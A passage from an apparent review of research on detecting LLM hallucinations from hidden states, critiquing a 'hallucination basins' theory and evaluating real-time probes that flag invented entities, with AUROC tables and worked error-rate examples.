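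This test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any sign in one model's states that it will answer correctly is a sign that the other will answer incorrectly. The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to the model. But whether an answer will be correct depends mostly on the question's difficulty, which any competent model can estimate. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in a factual question, without its grammar, were enough for a substantial part of the prediction.

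They also probed hidden states only at the question, before the model had answered, so their results concern whether the model will answer correctly. The hidden states could give no advance sign of failure and still mark the answer as false after the model has written it.

### Recall and fabrication as basins

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose that fabrication has its own region of latent space. A basin is a region that draws in nearby hidden states, as a valley collects water. They locate the centre of the basin, μ, by averaging the hidden states for about 1,000 uninformative prompts such as "The" and "Hello". A layer contracts towards the centre if:

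distance from the centre after the layer ≤ α × distance before it, with α below 1

If α is 0.8, ten such layers reduce the distance to about 11% of its starting value. Little of the difference between prompts would then remain, and the model would give a generic answer.

This picture fits unassociated errors, whose hidden states resemble one another. For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney expect several basins that overlap with the truth, because the model is confidently retrieving something it learned. They also expect little separation for summaries, since a text has many acceptable ones. They therefore agree with Cheang and colleagues about which falsehoods are hard to detect.

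To test it, they measured how well they could tell true texts from false ones by the distance from each text's hidden state to the average state for each group. The table gives AUROCs at the best layer. The small models have one to three billion parameters.

| Task | Four small models | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts (MuSiQue) | 0.91–1.00 | not reported | not reported |
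| Factual questions (HaluEval) | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.52–0.73 | not reported | not reported |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.51–0.68 | not reported | not reported |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The small models' results roughly match the prediction, but the two larger models show the reverse, separating misconceptions best and factual questions poorly. The paper's discussion doesn't address this reversal, and it describes the TruthfulQA results as close to chance in all models, which the reported scores contradict. The larger models had far fewer examples for factual questions (1,000 instead of 20,000), but that doesn't explain why TruthfulQA became so much easier.

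The best scores are suspicious too. Llama 3.2 1B reached 1.00 on MuSiQue at layer 1, and two other small models did so at layer 3. A model has hardly begun to retrieve a fact by then, so the probe was probably detecting differences in the texts' wording or format. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the same kind of problem in other popular benchmarks.

The theory has a gap as well. One theorem sets a minimum for how widely the states for true answers spread, relative to those for false ones:

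spread of true ÷ spread of false ≥ C × log(number of valid answers + 1)

Under the theorem, the minimum ratio rises with the number of valid answers, so summaries should have the highest ratio. Cherukuri and Varshney expected and measured the opposite, with ratios of 1.8 to 10 for factual questions and 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries, so the theorem can't be right as written.

Finally, they moved the hidden states of true answers towards the average for false ones and report that the probability of fabrication rose. By their description, a classifier trained on the same two groups estimates this probability. Its estimate would rise as a state approaches the false group, even if the model's answer stayed the same. The experiment therefore adds little evidence that a basin causes fabrication.

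### Detecting invented names in long answers

A detector can be useful even when it is unclear what it detects. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They chose these entities because each one occupies specific tokens, whereas a claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

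They had models write long, detailed answers and asked Claude 4 Sonnet to check each entity with a web search. An entity counted as fabricated if the search contradicted it or found too little evidence. A linear probe near the top of the model then learned to turn the hidden state h at each token into a probability:

probability of fabrication = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only one part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the "02" may be wrong. This matches Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens.

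The researchers also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable matrices to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

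The training data contained no medical conversations or maths problems. The maths result seems to conflict with the finding that truth probes don't transfer between skills. But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.85 on maths, the same as semantic entropy, so in that model at least, the probe did no better than measuring uncertainty from the model's output.

Probes trained on one model also worked on text from another, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. Obeso and colleagues infer that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model, and this fits the results of Ashuach and colleagues. A probe on a second model can't detect whether the first one recalled a fact, but it may detect whether the second model represents the entity as familiar or as plausible in that sentence. Probes on larger models did better,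 perhaps because those models store more facts.

The labels are imperfect, which affects both the training and the scores. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Even the stronger probe is not reliable enough for general use. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine entities in long factual answers, it catches 72% of the fabricated ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them fabricated. The probe would flag about 14 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 genuine ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. The researchers also had a model stop and decline whenever a score passed a threshold. Reducing fabrication meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

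Obeso and colleagues designed the probes to detect invented entities, and they name false relations between real entities as the main gap. For example, the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is false, but the person and the city are both real, and the model strongly associates the two. They don't report how often the probes catch such errors. Cheang and colleagues recommend that future tests score associated and unassociated errors separately, which would show whether a detector can catch the associated ones.
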